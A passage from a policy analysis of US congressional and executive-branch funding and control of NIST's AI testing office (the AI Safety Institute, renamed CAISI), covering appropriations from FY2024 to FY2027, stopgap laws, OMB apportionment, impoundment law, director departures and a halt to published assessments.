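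The four senators asked the right subcommittee for exactly the sum that later appeared in the statement. This is good evidence that their request mattered, although the Biden administration also wanted the institute and the appropriators might have funded it anyway. FedScoop reported that the lawmakers had wanted the $10 million on top of NIST's other money. If so, they got the amount they requested, but not as an addition to NIST's other funding.

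Schumer's role in the sentence itself is harder to establish. He worked closely with three of the four signatories and dealt with Murray throughout the negotiations, so he could easily have pressed for the money in private, but no public document confirms that he did. His part in the wider deal is clear and was probably necessary, because without a topline and a package that could pass, Congress would have had to extend the previous year's funding, which included no allocation for the institute. In its signing notice, reproduced in Vote Smart's *Bill Signed* (2024), the White House thanked Schumer and the other seven leaders and appropriators who had announced the deal.

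### The $32 billion roadmap

Schumer's Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group wanted much more AI spending. In 2023 it held three briefings for senators and nine private forums with more than 150 outside experts. In a policy roadmap published on 15 May 2024, the group urged the White House and Senate appropriators to reach "at least $32 billion per year" for non-defense AI innovation as soon as possible.

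Some press coverage, including *Chuck Schumer-led group calls for $32 billion emergency spending on AI* (Jalonick, 2024), reported the target as $32 billion over three years, but the roadmap gives $32 billion as an annual figure. It took that figure from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an expert panel that reported to Congress in 2021. According to *Senate AI Blueprint Proposes ‘Emergency’ R&D Surge* (Ambrose, 2024), the commission estimated that agencies had spent about $1 billion on such research in FY2020 and proposed doubling this every year for five years, which comes to $32 billion.

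Actual spending had reached only about $3 billion by FY2023, of which $1.8 billion was for work focused mainly on AI. Congress would have had to increase the total more than tenfold while the caps from the debt-ceiling law still applied. The working group therefore proposed emergency appropriations, which do not count against such caps. Schumer had helped win similar funding for the semiconductor industry in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. "We're going to figure out the best way to get it done," he said at the launch, adding that defense spending on AI should probably rise by about as much.

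The working group listed the AI Safety Institute among its priorities for the emergency money, in an item that also covered NIST's other AI testing facilities and repairs to NIST's aging buildings. It did not suggest a sum for the institute. In the same list, it asked Congress to pass a specific bill authorizing a shared computing resource for AI researchers, but it requested only funding for the institute.

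Schumer said in FedScoop's *Government AI funding among priorities in Senate working group roadmap* that whatever Congress accomplished was "going to be done by the committees". He planned to take the proposals to Johnson, whose agreement he would need. TechNet, which represents technology executives, welcomed the support for the institute. Accountable Tech, which campaigns against the industry's power, complained that the roadmap was specific about the industry's priorities but vague about the harms.

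Congress never passed the emergency package. The institute got some extra support in July 2024, but it came from the executive branch's Technology Modernization Fund (Nihill and Alder, 2024, *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute, upgrades to nuclear emergency response*). The FY2026 spending law still capped the office's funding at $10 million. A majority leader with a strong interest in AI had published a detailed spending target with Republican partners, but the target made no visible difference to the office's annual allocation.

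Hickok and Rotenberg, who had urged Schumer in 2023 to hold public hearings, argue in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026) that the group's private forums left the press and public with little understanding of the proposals or of the need to act. They note that several bipartisan AI bills stalled while Schumer was leader. He blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations. Public hearings might have helped those bills, but they would have been less likely to produce $29 billion a year in new spending under the caps.

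### Thune's two years as leader

Thune, who had sponsored AI legislation, became majority leader in January 2025, when Republicans took control of the Senate. Congress did not finish a regular CJS bill for FY2025, so the FY2026 law is the only full CJS bill from his time as leader. Comparing it with Schumer's is useful because so much else had changed.

| | FY2024 CJS package | FY2026 CJS package |
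|---|---|---|
| Senate majority leader | Schumer, Democrat | Thune, Republican |
| President | Biden | Trump |
| Spending bills in the package | six | three |
| House vote | 339–85 | 397–28 |
| Senate vote | 75–22 | 82–15 |
| Date signed | 9 March 2024 | 23 January 2026 |
| Ceiling for the AI office | $10 million | $10 million |

Both packages passed easily after long delays. Talking Points Memo's *Senate Takes Big Step Toward Funding Gov’t* notes that the second followed a shutdown of more than 40 days, the longest in American history at the time. The parties were fighting over health insurance subsidies, not NIST or AI testing, but NIST's regular funding could not advance until they settled that dispute.

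Senior appropriators again did much of the work of moving the spending bills. In January 2026, a dispute over an earmark threatened to derail the CJS bill, and the top appropriators from both parties calmed the objectors in their own parties, according to the law firm Steptoe's newsletter, *The Topline* (2026). Appropriators also had a say in how bills were packaged. When the Senate still had six spending bills to finish, Moran told Roll Call that he expected the chamber to combine whatever the House could pass into one package (*Six fiscal 2026 spending bills done, six more to go*, 2026).

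Two laws are too few to measure how much a leader matters, and the sum may have stayed at $10 million because appropriators tend to start from the previous figure. Still, the comparison suggests that the office does not need a particular party or leader in charge of the Senate to keep its allocation, though getting a larger one has been harder under both leaders.

### What changes in January 2027

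Democrats won control of both chambers in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and a 56–44 majority in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). On 1 December, Senate Democrats chose Schumer to return as majority leader, by 38 votes to 12 over Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, according to Associated Press updates on WPXI.

Schumer will regain control of the Senate schedule and have a stronger position in topline talks. In 2024 he had to negotiate with a Republican speaker, but from January the speaker is likely to be Jeffries. Murray is due to chair Senate Appropriations again, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). She and Schumer handled the institute's first allocation.

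AI has also become more important to Democrats. Schumer's spokeswoman promised "an ambitious AI agenda" for January in WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wants a select committee to coordinate the work. Van Hollen supported a joint committee of both chambers, but Schumer has not taken a position on one. Such a panel could draw attention to the testing office, but the Appropriations Committees would still control the office's money.

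With 56 votes, Democrats will need at least four Republicans to end debate on a spending bill. Van Hollen had talked of changing the Senate's rules to make it easier to pass Democratic priorities, according to CBS News' *Schumer elected Senate majority leader, defeating progressive challenge from Van Hollen*, but he lost the race for majority leader. Some Republican help on AI safety is plausible. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee until January, told the Associated Press he hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk.

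President Trump can still veto bills, and Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House to reach the two-thirds required to override him. This is a serious obstacle to laws that some Democrats want, such as the ban on developing superintelligent AI that Bernie Sanders described in *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats* (McQue, 2026). It matters less for CAISI's allocation, because Trump would have to veto the whole CJS bill to stop it, and his own administration has asked Congress to raise the office's funding to $28 million.

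The new majority could change the form of the office's allocation as well as its size. Schumer could encourage Murray to move the sum into the text of the spending law, but he would still need the House, 60 senators and the president's signature. A larger figure in the explanatory statement would be easier to negotiate but would not bind NIST.

The timing is also uncertain. Murray wants a short continuing resolution into January so the new majority can negotiate the FY2027 bills. Until then Thune controls the Senate floor, and the package he began to move on 3 December could determine how much of the year's spending is left for Schumer to influence.

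## What the office received each year, and how stopgap laws held it there

Congress has passed two regular CJS laws since the AI office opened, for FY2024 and FY2026, and both came with a ceiling of $10 million for the office. Congress passed only stopgaps for FY2025, and it had not finished the FY2027 bill by 5 December 2026. NIST operated without a regular spending law for the current fiscal year on about 545 of the roughly 1,000 days since the first allocation.

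Stopgap laws explain only part of the flat funding. In FY2026, Congress passed a regular appropriations law and still left the ceiling unchanged.

### The record since FY2024

Figures in the table are for the office itself unless marked otherwise.

| | President's request | House appropriators | Senate appropriators | Enacted | Date signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FY2024 | none | none | none | up to $10 million | 9 March 2024 |
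| FY2025 | $47.7 million more for all NIST AI work | bill not enacted | bill not enacted | full-year CR, no new figure | 15 March 2025 |
| FY2026 | NIST cut by $325 million | NIST: $1.28 billion | NIST: $1.6 billion | up to $10 million | 23 January 2026 |
| FY2027 | increase from $11 million to $27 million | up to $15 million | NIST: $1.1 billion | CR to 11 December 2026 | 2 September 2026 |

The FY2024 row is blank before the final law because the president's request and both chambers' bills predated the institute. Delay helped the institute that year, because if Congress had finished by 1 October 2023, as the budget calendar requires, the FY2024 law would have left it out. The next regular CJS law did not come until January 2026.

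For FY2026, the Trump administration proposed cutting NIST's budget by $325 million, but a House subcommittee raised it to $1.28 billion, MeriTalk reported. The Senate committee approved $1.6 billion (Friedman, 2025, *Senate appropriators advance fiscal 2026 spending bill to support NIST*), and the final law provided $1.85 billion. Appropriators in both parties were willing to overrule the president on NIST's budget, but they did not raise CAISI's funding ceiling.

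NIST's papers put CAISI's FY2026 funding at $11 million, $1 million above that ceiling. Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research, and NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists $56 million for AI in FY2026, also $1 million more. NIST may have added $1 million to the minimum and counted it as CAISI's, though the match could be a coincidence.

### How a continuing resolution works

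A continuing resolution gives each account a "rate for operations", an annual sum that usually equals the amount in the previous year's law. The agency receives that sum prorated for the days the resolution covers. The current resolution covers 72 days, from 1 October to 11 December 2026. At the FY2026 rate, CAISI's $10 million ceiling comes to about $2.0 million for that period. An extension to 31 March would bring the totals to 182 days and about $5.0 million.

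These sums are only a guide, because the rate applies to the whole STRS account. NIST could give CAISI more by giving other programs less, subject to the notice rules for reprogramming, and it can use money left over from earlier years. But the standard terms of a continuing resolution require agencies to take only the most limited funding actions needed to keep existing work going. A cautious budget officer will not let an office spend at a rate Congress has not yet approved.

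Stopgap laws also normally bar agencies from starting any activity that had no funding the year before. CAISI can keep testing models, including new ones, because testing is existing work. A new grant program would probably have to wait for a regular appropriations law.

Under these terms, a program that needs the same amount as last year loses only some purchasing power to inflation. A program that the president wants to cut benefits, because it keeps its old funding for as long as the stopgap lasts. The terms are hardest on a program that is due to grow. Even if its managers have a budget request, a favorable committee report and a list of candidates, they cannot responsibly offer permanent jobs when they have only ten weeks' funding at the old rate.

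Congress can give a program a different sum or different terms by writing an exception, called an anomaly, into the resolution. The White House budget office sends Congress a list of the anomalies it wants, and congressional negotiators decide which to accept. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) describes anomalies as a way to ensure "that programs don't break" while a resolution is in force. By that standard, an agency has a strong case if a delay would trigger a penalty or stop a production line, and a weaker one if it only wants to do more.

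### FY2025, a full year at the old level

President Biden sent Congress his FY2025 budget two days after he signed the institute's first allocation. He asked for $47.7 million more for NIST's AI work, which would have nearly doubled the $51 million NIST received for AI that year. The request covered all of NIST's AI programs, so the institute would have received only part of the increase.

Congress never completed a regular CJS bill for FY2025. It passed short stopgaps until March 2025 and then a continuing resolution for the rest of the fiscal year. Schumer, by then the minority leader, voted to let that bill through rather than risk a shutdown.

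In the full-year resolution, Congress made exceptions to raise funding for two Justice Department accounts and remove the earmarks from the CJS accounts (Congressional Research Service, 2026). It made no such exception for NIST's AI work. Excluding earmarks, the STRS account was $857.159 million in both FY2024 and FY2025. Congress published no new explanatory statement with the law, so the FY2024 sentence remained its latest guidance on the institute.

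This is the clearest case of a stopgap blocking an increase, but the institute may not have lost much. By March 2025 Trump had rescinded Biden's AI order, and his administration had little reason to defend Biden's budget request. A regular bill negotiated that month could easily have kept the $10 million ceiling.

NIST also left much of its AI money unused. Its budget submission compares what each program received in FY2025 with what it obligated (committed through salaries, contracts and grants).

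| NIST program, FY2025 | Appropriated | Obligated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | $51.0 million | $38.2 million | 75% |
| Quantum science | $62.0 million | $60.2 million | 97% |
| Biotechnology | $41.1 million | $40.2 million | 98% |

All three programs worked under the same resolution, and only the AI program fell far short. These figures do not separate CAISI from NIST's other AI work, so the office may have used its full share. Still, a quarter of NIST's appropriated AI money went unused that year, so a lack of appropriations was probably not the main limit on its AI work. STRS money does not expire, and NIST planned to obligate $70 million on AI in FY2026, about $14 million more than that year's appropriation.

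### The FY2027 request

The Trump administration's FY2027 budget proposes raising CAISI's funding by $16 million, from a base of $11 million to $27 million, according to NIST's budget submission. Gates and Szakal gave a figure of $28 million in slides they presented in June. They seem to have added the whole $17 million increase in NIST's AI budget to CAISI's base, but about $0.9 million of that increase covers inflation across all of NIST's AI work.

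About $11 million of the increase would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign models for capabilities, vulnerabilities and national security threats. The other $5 million would pay for research and publishing evaluations. NIST wants 34 new positions, but it expects to fill them gradually and budgets for only 25 full-time workers in the first year. Their pay and benefits would come to about $5.1 million. Most of the rest of the increase would go to contracts, equipment, communications and other services.

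NIST also sets a target for CAISI to publish eight evaluation reports on frontier models in FY2027 and twelve a year from FY2029 if it receives the increase. Without the increase, the office would publish four, rising to five. The number of reports is a crude measure of a testing office's work, but it gives appropriators a specific output to fund.

NIST's request includes a program increase only for CAISI. The administration would cut nine other research programs by a combined $145 million from an inflation-adjusted base. NIST's laboratory funding would fall 14 percent, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, and CAISI's share of it would rise from 1.3 percent to 3.7 percent.

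Cuts on that scale would affect any office inside NIST. CAISI tests whether models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and it can draw on NIST's specialists in those fields. The administration would cut NIST's cybersecurity program by 5 percent and its biotechnology program by 35 percent. NIST does not propose to eliminate any positions in the nine programs. In quantum and biotechnology, it would cut spending on contracts, grants, supplies and equipment, so CAISI might still have specialists to consult, but with less money for their laboratories.

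The cuts would also make CAISI's increase harder to protect. In FY2026, a NIST director could free at most $11 million for other programs by closing CAISI. Under the request, the director could free $27 million while nine other programs were short of money. An explanatory statement that gave CAISI "up to" $27 million would not prevent the director from doing this.

### What the appropriators offered

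The House Appropriations Committee gave CAISI less than a third of the requested increase. Its *FY27 Commerce Justice Science and Related Agencies Report* (2026), printed in May, provides up to $15 million. In April, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, had urged the committee's leaders to fund NIST's AI work fully.

Part of that increase would go to work other than testing. The committee directs NIST to use some of the $15 million to run a grant program on the security of AI chips and ways to verify their location, and then to publish voluntary standards. It doesn't set an amount for the grants, but if they cost $5 million, CAISI would have the same $10 million as before for everything else.

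The committee adds other work without funding it. It supports CAISI's role in securing AI systems and gives NIST 180 days to create a voluntary framework for securing them throughout their use. NIST would also have to publish guidance on the security risks of open-source models within 180 days. The report also asks for AI resources for small businesses and encourages work on standards for AI agents. NIST could assign some of these tasks to staff outside CAISI, but they would all draw on the same pool of people who understand AI.

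The House bill would cut funding for NIST's laboratories to $725.4 million, slightly below the president's request, while providing $274.6 million for earmarks in the same account, according to Gates and Szakal. Outside the laboratories, it would keep the $175 million manufacturing program that the administration wants to abolish. The committee tells NIST to spend at least as much of its laboratory funding on quantum science as it did in FY2026, which was $90 million by NIST's count. That would leave about $635 million for all other laboratory programs, including CAISI, compared with $754 million in FY2026.

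The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its CJS bill on 12 November, six months after the House committee printed its report. The summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST as a whole and no separate figure for CAISI. The accompanying *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* opens with general support for AI research at NIST and two other science agencies. The House bill would give NIST about $1.3 billion, or just over $1.0 billion without earmarks, so the two chambers may not differ much on funding for the agency's own programs. The Senate text is still marked as a draft for markup, and its figures could change.

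### The stopgap that expires on 11 December 2026

Congress had not enacted any of these figures when FY2027 began. The House cleared a continuing resolution on 1 September, according to Roll Call's *Funding extension clears House, avoiding shutdown threat* (2026), and Trump signed it the next day. Congress acted a month early to avoid a funding fight before the midterm elections, as CBS News explains in *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*. By 30 November, the House had passed three of the twelve regular FY2027 bills and the Senate had passed none, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits*.

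On 23 November the White House sent Congress a twelve-page list of anomalies for the next stopgap, which it assumed would run to 31 March 2027. *White House Sends Congress ‘Anomalies’ Requests for Stopgap Funding* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports requests for 22 Pentagon programs, including $5 billion for the Golden Dome missile defense system. The civilian requests include $2 billion for NASA's Artemis moon program, more than $2 billion for fighting wildfires, and $70 million for tracking biological threats and infectious diseases.

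Rosenberg, Akin and CBS News do not mention CAISI, but they concentrate on the largest and most disputed requests and could have omitted $16 million for an AI office. If the White House did leave CAISI out of its requests, it was content to let its own proposed increase wait until at least April.

CAISI would have to compete with the items on the list. According to Rosenberg, the administration warned in the list that failing to fund Tomahawk missile production by June 2027 could cost the military as much as $4.4 billion in cancellation fees, and it also warned of costs and delays for a new battleship. For CAISI, the administration could say that the office would publish four reports in the year instead of eight, based on NIST's targets.

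By 5 December Congress had not passed another stopgap, and nobody prominent in the talks expected it to finish the regular bills first. Mike Rounds, who sits on the Senate Appropriations Committee and signed the senators' letter for the institute's first $10 million, expected a stopgap lasting until February or March, according to *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026). Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House committee, preferred February. On 5 December Joe Courtney, a House Democrat from Connecticut, predicted an extension into March with anomalies for "urgent issues", according to Defense Daily's *Courtney Sees CR Extending Into March With Defense Increase Over FY ‘26*. The main disputes were over the Iran war and defense spending.

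A stopgap to the end of March would also keep NIST's laboratories at the old rate, so for six months they would avoid the cuts that both the president and the House committee want. CAISI would go without its increase during that time. Akin expects the delay to let the new Democratic majorities revisit spending levels, which could help both CAISI and NIST.

### How much the stopgaps explain

Annual appropriations do not by themselves keep programs small, since other NIST technology programs grew under them. Between FY2025 and FY2026, NIST's budget for quantum science rose 45 percent, from $62 million to $90 million, and its biotechnology budget rose 40 percent, from $41.1 million to $57.4 million. Both budgets come from the account that pays for CAISI, and they grew while NIST's total laboratory funding fell slightly. NIST's AI budget rose 10 percent, and CAISI's ceiling did not change.

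In FY2026 the stopgaps only delayed the office's money, and the appropriators decided the amount. They may have had good reasons. CAISI had recently changed its name and mission, NIST had not used all of its AI money, and the administration had requested a deep cut to the agency's budget. Or they may just have repeated the last figure they had agreed on. In that case the FY2025 stopgap did some harm after it ended, because it left a two-year-old figure as the starting point.

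Funding also depends on what the administration requests. An administration that wants an increase has to justify it and defend it at hearings, and appropriators seldom provide money that an agency has not requested. When the Trump administration asked for a larger CAISI in FY2027, the House committee raised the ceiling by half within months, to $15 million. That was still far below the request, and no stopgap law forced the committee to choose that figure.

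The cost of the stopgap is easier to estimate for FY2027. If Congress had enacted the House figure on time, CAISI's ceiling for the period to 11 December would have been about $1.0 million higher than it is at the present rate of $11 million a year. Under the full request, it would have been about $3.2 million higher. By 31 March, those differences would grow to about $2.5 million and $8.0 million.

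Congress could still make up the loss by enacting a full year's increase in the spring. NIST would then have six months of the fiscal year left, and it could carry unspent money into FY2028. But it could not recover the lost time, which matters because CAISI tests new models as companies release them. If Congress instead extends the stopgap through September without an anomaly for CAISI, the office will have gone more than three years on its original allocation.

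## What the executive branch can do after Congress has voted the money

On 23 January 2026 President Trump signed the law that put $1.25 billion into NIST's STRS account for FY2026. NIST could not use most of it until the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) released the money, the administration approved NIST's spend plan, and NIST divided the account among its programs. Officials could have delayed or shrunk CAISI's share at any of these steps. The money came late but apparently in full, though CAISI's leadership and its freedom to publish fared much worse that year.

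### How OMB releases the money

OMB releases appropriations through apportionment, a written decision on how much an agency may commit and when. Congress created the system to keep agencies from using up their money early in the year, and an agency that commits more than OMB has released breaks the law. OMB has 30 days to act after the president signs a spending law, according to the trade publication R&D World. Until then, agencies receive a small automatic release, which OMB restricted in 2025 to essential expenses such as salaries.

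OMB did not release the full STRS account until 77 days after Trump signed the law. In two letters in March, OMB (2026) provided money for a few weeks at a time.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after signing |
|---|---|---|
| 23 January | Trump signs the FY2026 law | 0 |
| 22 February | OMB's 30-day deadline | 30 |
| 6 March | OMB releases 15 more days of money | 42 |
| 9 March | Spend plans due in Congress | 45 |
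| 20 March | OMB releases money through 10 April | 56 |
| 27 March | NIST is still waiting for approval of its spend plan | 63 |
| 10 April | OMB releases the full account | 77 |

Both letters also covered NIST's construction account and NOAA's main operating account, so OMB was not singling out CAISI. OMB calculated the short releases with the method in its budget circular. If the restriction to essential expenses also applied to them, CAISI could have paid its staff but would have had trouble signing new contracts for computing or outside experts. NIST could also draw on about $49 million left over from earlier years, which OMB had released in September 2025. CAISI kept testing, since NIST lists an April evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro.

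OpenOMB, a website that publishes these decisions, shows the full release in *Scientific and Technical Research and Services*. OMB gave NIST about $908 million in four quarterly amounts and put earmarks and a few other items on separate lines. CAISI does not have its own line, but OMB could create one if it wanted to control the office's money directly. It did so for NIST's Office of Law Enforcement Standards, which received only $2.9 million.

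OMB can also attach conditions in legally binding footnotes. The only footnote on the STRS account deals with old bills. But OpenOMB's *Agency Operations and Award Management* shows that OMB required a further spend plan for one National Science Foundation account within 15 days, with milestones and expected contracts. With a similar footnote, the White House could make CAISI justify each group of tests before paying for it.

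Slow releases do the most damage to agencies that give out grants. AAU, an association of research universities, reports in *What is “Slow Spending?”* (2026) that the National Institutes of Health had made 66 percent fewer new awards by the end of February 2026 than in the same period of earlier years, and it blames OMB. CAISI mainly does testing, so it is less exposed, but the chip-security grants that the House committee wants it to fund in FY2027 would be easier to delay.

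### The spend plan and NIST's choices

An administration could most easily shrink CAISI through the spend plan, which NIST drafts and officials above NIST must approve. Federal Budget IQ noted that appropriators wanted the FY2026 plans before they held oversight hearings or made their first decisions on FY2027.

Commerce almost certainly missed the deadline of 9 March. At a meeting of its advisory committee later that month, NIST (2026) reported that it was still awaiting executive-branch approval. Slides from 16 June, more than three months after the deadline, again show the plan "under Executive Branch review", but they are poor evidence that it was still pending. Gates and Szakal used the same box in their slides of 27 March, on a timeline that also includes steps already finished, and OMB had released the whole account in April.

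The Energy Department's FY2025 plan shows how far an agency can depart from what Congress expected. Congress had provided $318 million for solar energy, and the department allocated $41.9 million, a cut of 87 percent, according to the Office of Senator Patty Murray (2026). Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, the senior Democrat on the House subcommittee for energy spending, challenged the plan before GAO, and they could cite a specific amount that Congress had provided. CAISI's funding is worded as "up to $10,000,000", so the same percentage cut would leave it with about $1.3 million and still fit that wording.

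NIST seems to have treated CAISI well in FY2026, when its laboratory funding fell by $13.25 million and it had to choose which programs to cut. In March, Gates and Szakal told the advisory committee that NIST would protect critical and emerging technologies, communications, cybersecurity and measurement services, and spread the reduction across everything else. AI normally counts as an emerging technology, and NIST's budget papers list $11 million for CAISI that year. This is only a planned figure, and NIST left a quarter of its AI money uncommitted in FY2025. Still, nothing suggests that anyone used the spend plan to restrict the office's funding.

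### Why impoundment law offers little protection

Congress passed the Impoundment Control Act in 1974 to limit the president's power to withhold appropriated money, after President Nixon had refused to spend large sums. The president can ask Congress to rescind, or cancel, funds and can withhold them for up to 45 days of congressional session while Congress considers the request. If Congress does not agree, the agency must make the money available. The president can also defer spending for a few reasons, such as a contingency, but not simply because of opposition to the program.

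GAO applied that last rule to a program that pays for energy improvements in schools. The Energy Department had committed only 17 percent of the program's FY2025 money while it checked whether the projects fit Trump's agenda, Government Executive (2025) reported. In *Application of the Impoundment Control Act to Renew America's Schools Program Appropriations* (2025), GAO concluded that the department had broken the law by delaying the money for policy reasons. GAO reached a similar conclusion about canceled medical research grants (*Trump administration broke law by canceling DEI research grants, GAO finds*, The Cancer Letter).

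CAISI's supporters could not easily use these decisions, because Congress appropriated the money to the STRS account as a whole. If NIST took $6 million from CAISI and spent it on quantum research, it would not have withheld any money. If NIST refused to spend the $6 million at all because the administration disliked AI testing, that might well be an illegal impoundment. Even then, NIST could comply by spending the money on its other work.

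The law protects funding more strongly against being withheld when Congress has required the agency to spend it. In 2025 GAO found that the Department of Health and Human Services had illegally withheld money from Head Start, the federal preschool program. One of its reasons was that the program's statute requires the department to pay out the money in most circumstances, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Latest Round of Impoundment Decisions Shows the Importance of the GAO*. No statute requires NIST to spend anything on CAISI.

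CAISI has one advantage over programs with annual money. The FY2026 act makes the STRS appropriation available "until expended", according to the Congressional Record. When money expires on 30 September, a president can propose a rescission in late summer and hold the funds until they expire. STRS money would still be available in October, although CAISI could no longer do pre-release testing on models that came out while the funds were held.

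The administration is unlikely to propose rescinding CAISI's funding while it is asking Congress to more than double it. An administration that wanted a weaker office could also reassign its staff or change its instructions without withholding money.

### What changed without a vote on the mission

The first change came in January 2025, ten months after the institute received its allocation, when Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. The FY2024 explanatory statement had cited NIST's tasks under that order in the sentence before the allocation. NIST kept the money but lost the instructions that had shaped the institute's early work. Wired reported that managers soon told staff to focus on reducing "ideological bias" in the systems they evaluated, according to Capacity's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'*.

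Lutnick made the new direction official in June 2025 by renaming the office, saying that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". Alongside its voluntary agreements and model tests, the office would look for hidden weaknesses in foreign AI systems and resist foreign regulation the administration considered excessive, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. The reprogramming rules require notice before an agency renames an office but do not require a vote. Seven months later, appropriators adopted the new name in the FY2026 statement.

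The administration's wider staff cuts in 2025 also reached NIST, through dismissals of recent hires and offers of paid resignation. NIST's AI safety institute was especially exposed because it had opened only a year earlier, and new federal employees have weaker job protections. It is not clear how many of its staff left because of the cuts. Impoundment law would probably not have protected their jobs. GAO reviewed layoffs at the Department of Homeland Security in 2025 and found no illegal impoundment, Government Executive reported.

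#### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 the office lost its new director, Collin Burns, an AI researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. Burns left four days into the job, according to Khanna (2026), a letter to Lutnick from the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China. Accounts differ on who decided this and why. The White House asked Burns to resign, according to a Wall Street Journal report reprinted as Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, and some officials connected the request with the administration's feud with Anthropic. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites the Washington Post's account, in which the White House acted after learning that Burns had worked at Anthropic.

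The Commerce Department presented the switch from Burns to Chris Fall as an ordinary change of plan. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that Commerce chose Fall while Burns was still completing the hiring process. A department official thanked Burns and said it had decided on a different direction. Both accounts could be partly true, since Commerce may have formally chosen Fall after the White House objected.

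Fall resigned three months later, as the department confirmed in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Khanna's letter cites reports that the White House forced Fall out too, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that it forced out Burns. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head of the office and still held both jobs in November. Congress did not vote on any of these appointments or departures.

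#### The halt to published assessments

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, directing the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to create a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of advanced models. Some administration officials complained that CAISI was already doing this work, according to the Wall Street Journal report. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and others told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order, but it continued testing internally. In May, White House officials had also told CAISI to take down an announcement of its agreements with Microsoft, Google and xAI.

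The report relied on unnamed officials, but senators took it seriously. In *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, to let CAISI publish as much as possible. He argued that businesses needed its public findings about security flaws in Chinese models. Budd could only ask, because no law required CAISI to publish anything.

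The halt was partial. On 17 July the office released NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which found the Chinese model roughly as capable as an OpenAI model from the previous December. Later that month it published a joint evaluation with its British counterpart, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). By late 2026 it was also seeking public comment on draft guidance for measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks. The Associated Press therefore overstated the halt when it reported in November that the office had stopped publishing its research.

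But the office seems to have become less open. Both July assessments covered Chinese models. Khanna complained that its recent work on such models no longer included findings on propaganda and censorship, although studying both was one of CAISI's tasks under Trump's own AI Action Plan. The key findings on GLM-5.2 cover capabilities, safeguards and security. NIST's earlier *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did.

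#### Closer to the White House

In October 2026 the administration planned to move three of the office's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the office about six months earlier, around the time Burns left. A White House official blamed poor coordination with Commerce. The Associated Press reported that critics feared political staff would soften the office's findings, while others thought closer ties to the president could bring it more influence and money.

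### Did the lack of a statute hurt the office or help it survive?

The office survived a change of administration that could have closed it. According to MeriTalk, Jay Obernolte, the Republican who wants to write it into law, said that it had kept "many of the same functions" under both presidents. On one reading, it survived because Congress had never fixed its mission. Lutnick could rename the office, drop the language he disliked and present the results as his own. When it published its evaluation of DeepSeek, he credited Trump's AI Action Plan. If a 2024 law had required an "AI Safety Institute" to carry out Biden's program, the new administration might instead have left the office without staff or money.

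This argument is plausible for 2025, but the office had other advantages. It was cheap, its staff had skills rare in government, and OpenAI and Anthropic both worked with it. Kratsios also told Obernolte's committee that he supported a permanent law. More importantly, an office can be flexible even if it is established by statute. Congress could have given it broad duties to measure AI capabilities and risks, just as it has given NIST broad duties for measurement and standards. A new president could then have shifted the emphasis toward Chinese models without canceling the office's other work.

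The events of 2026 are better evidence that the lack of a statute left the office exposed. Within a few months the White House had restricted its publications, given related work to security agencies and begun to manage its senior staff. Transformer argues that a statute would help protect the office from political influence and prevent a hostile administration from easily abolishing it. The second claim is easier to accept, because a statute can preserve an office while the president still replaces the people who run it. In 2026 the administration removed all 22 members of the National Science Board, according to The California Tech's *All 22 National Science Board Members Removed* (2026), although that board has existed in law since 1950.

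A statute that only established CAISI and described its duties would therefore have stopped few of these changes. Congress would have needed more specific terms to stop most of them.

| Executive action | What a statute could have done |
|---|---|
| Revoking Order 14110 | Kept the office's duties in force, but not stopped the revocation |
| Renaming the office | Fixed its legal name |
| Changing its mission | Prevented officials from dropping required duties, but not from adding others |
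| Cutting its staff | Set a minimum for staff or spending |
| Removing Burns | Limited the reasons for dismissal |
| Halting published assessments | Required publication by set dates, with exceptions for classified material |
| Moving senior officials to the White House | Required the director to report only to NIST or the Commerce secretary |

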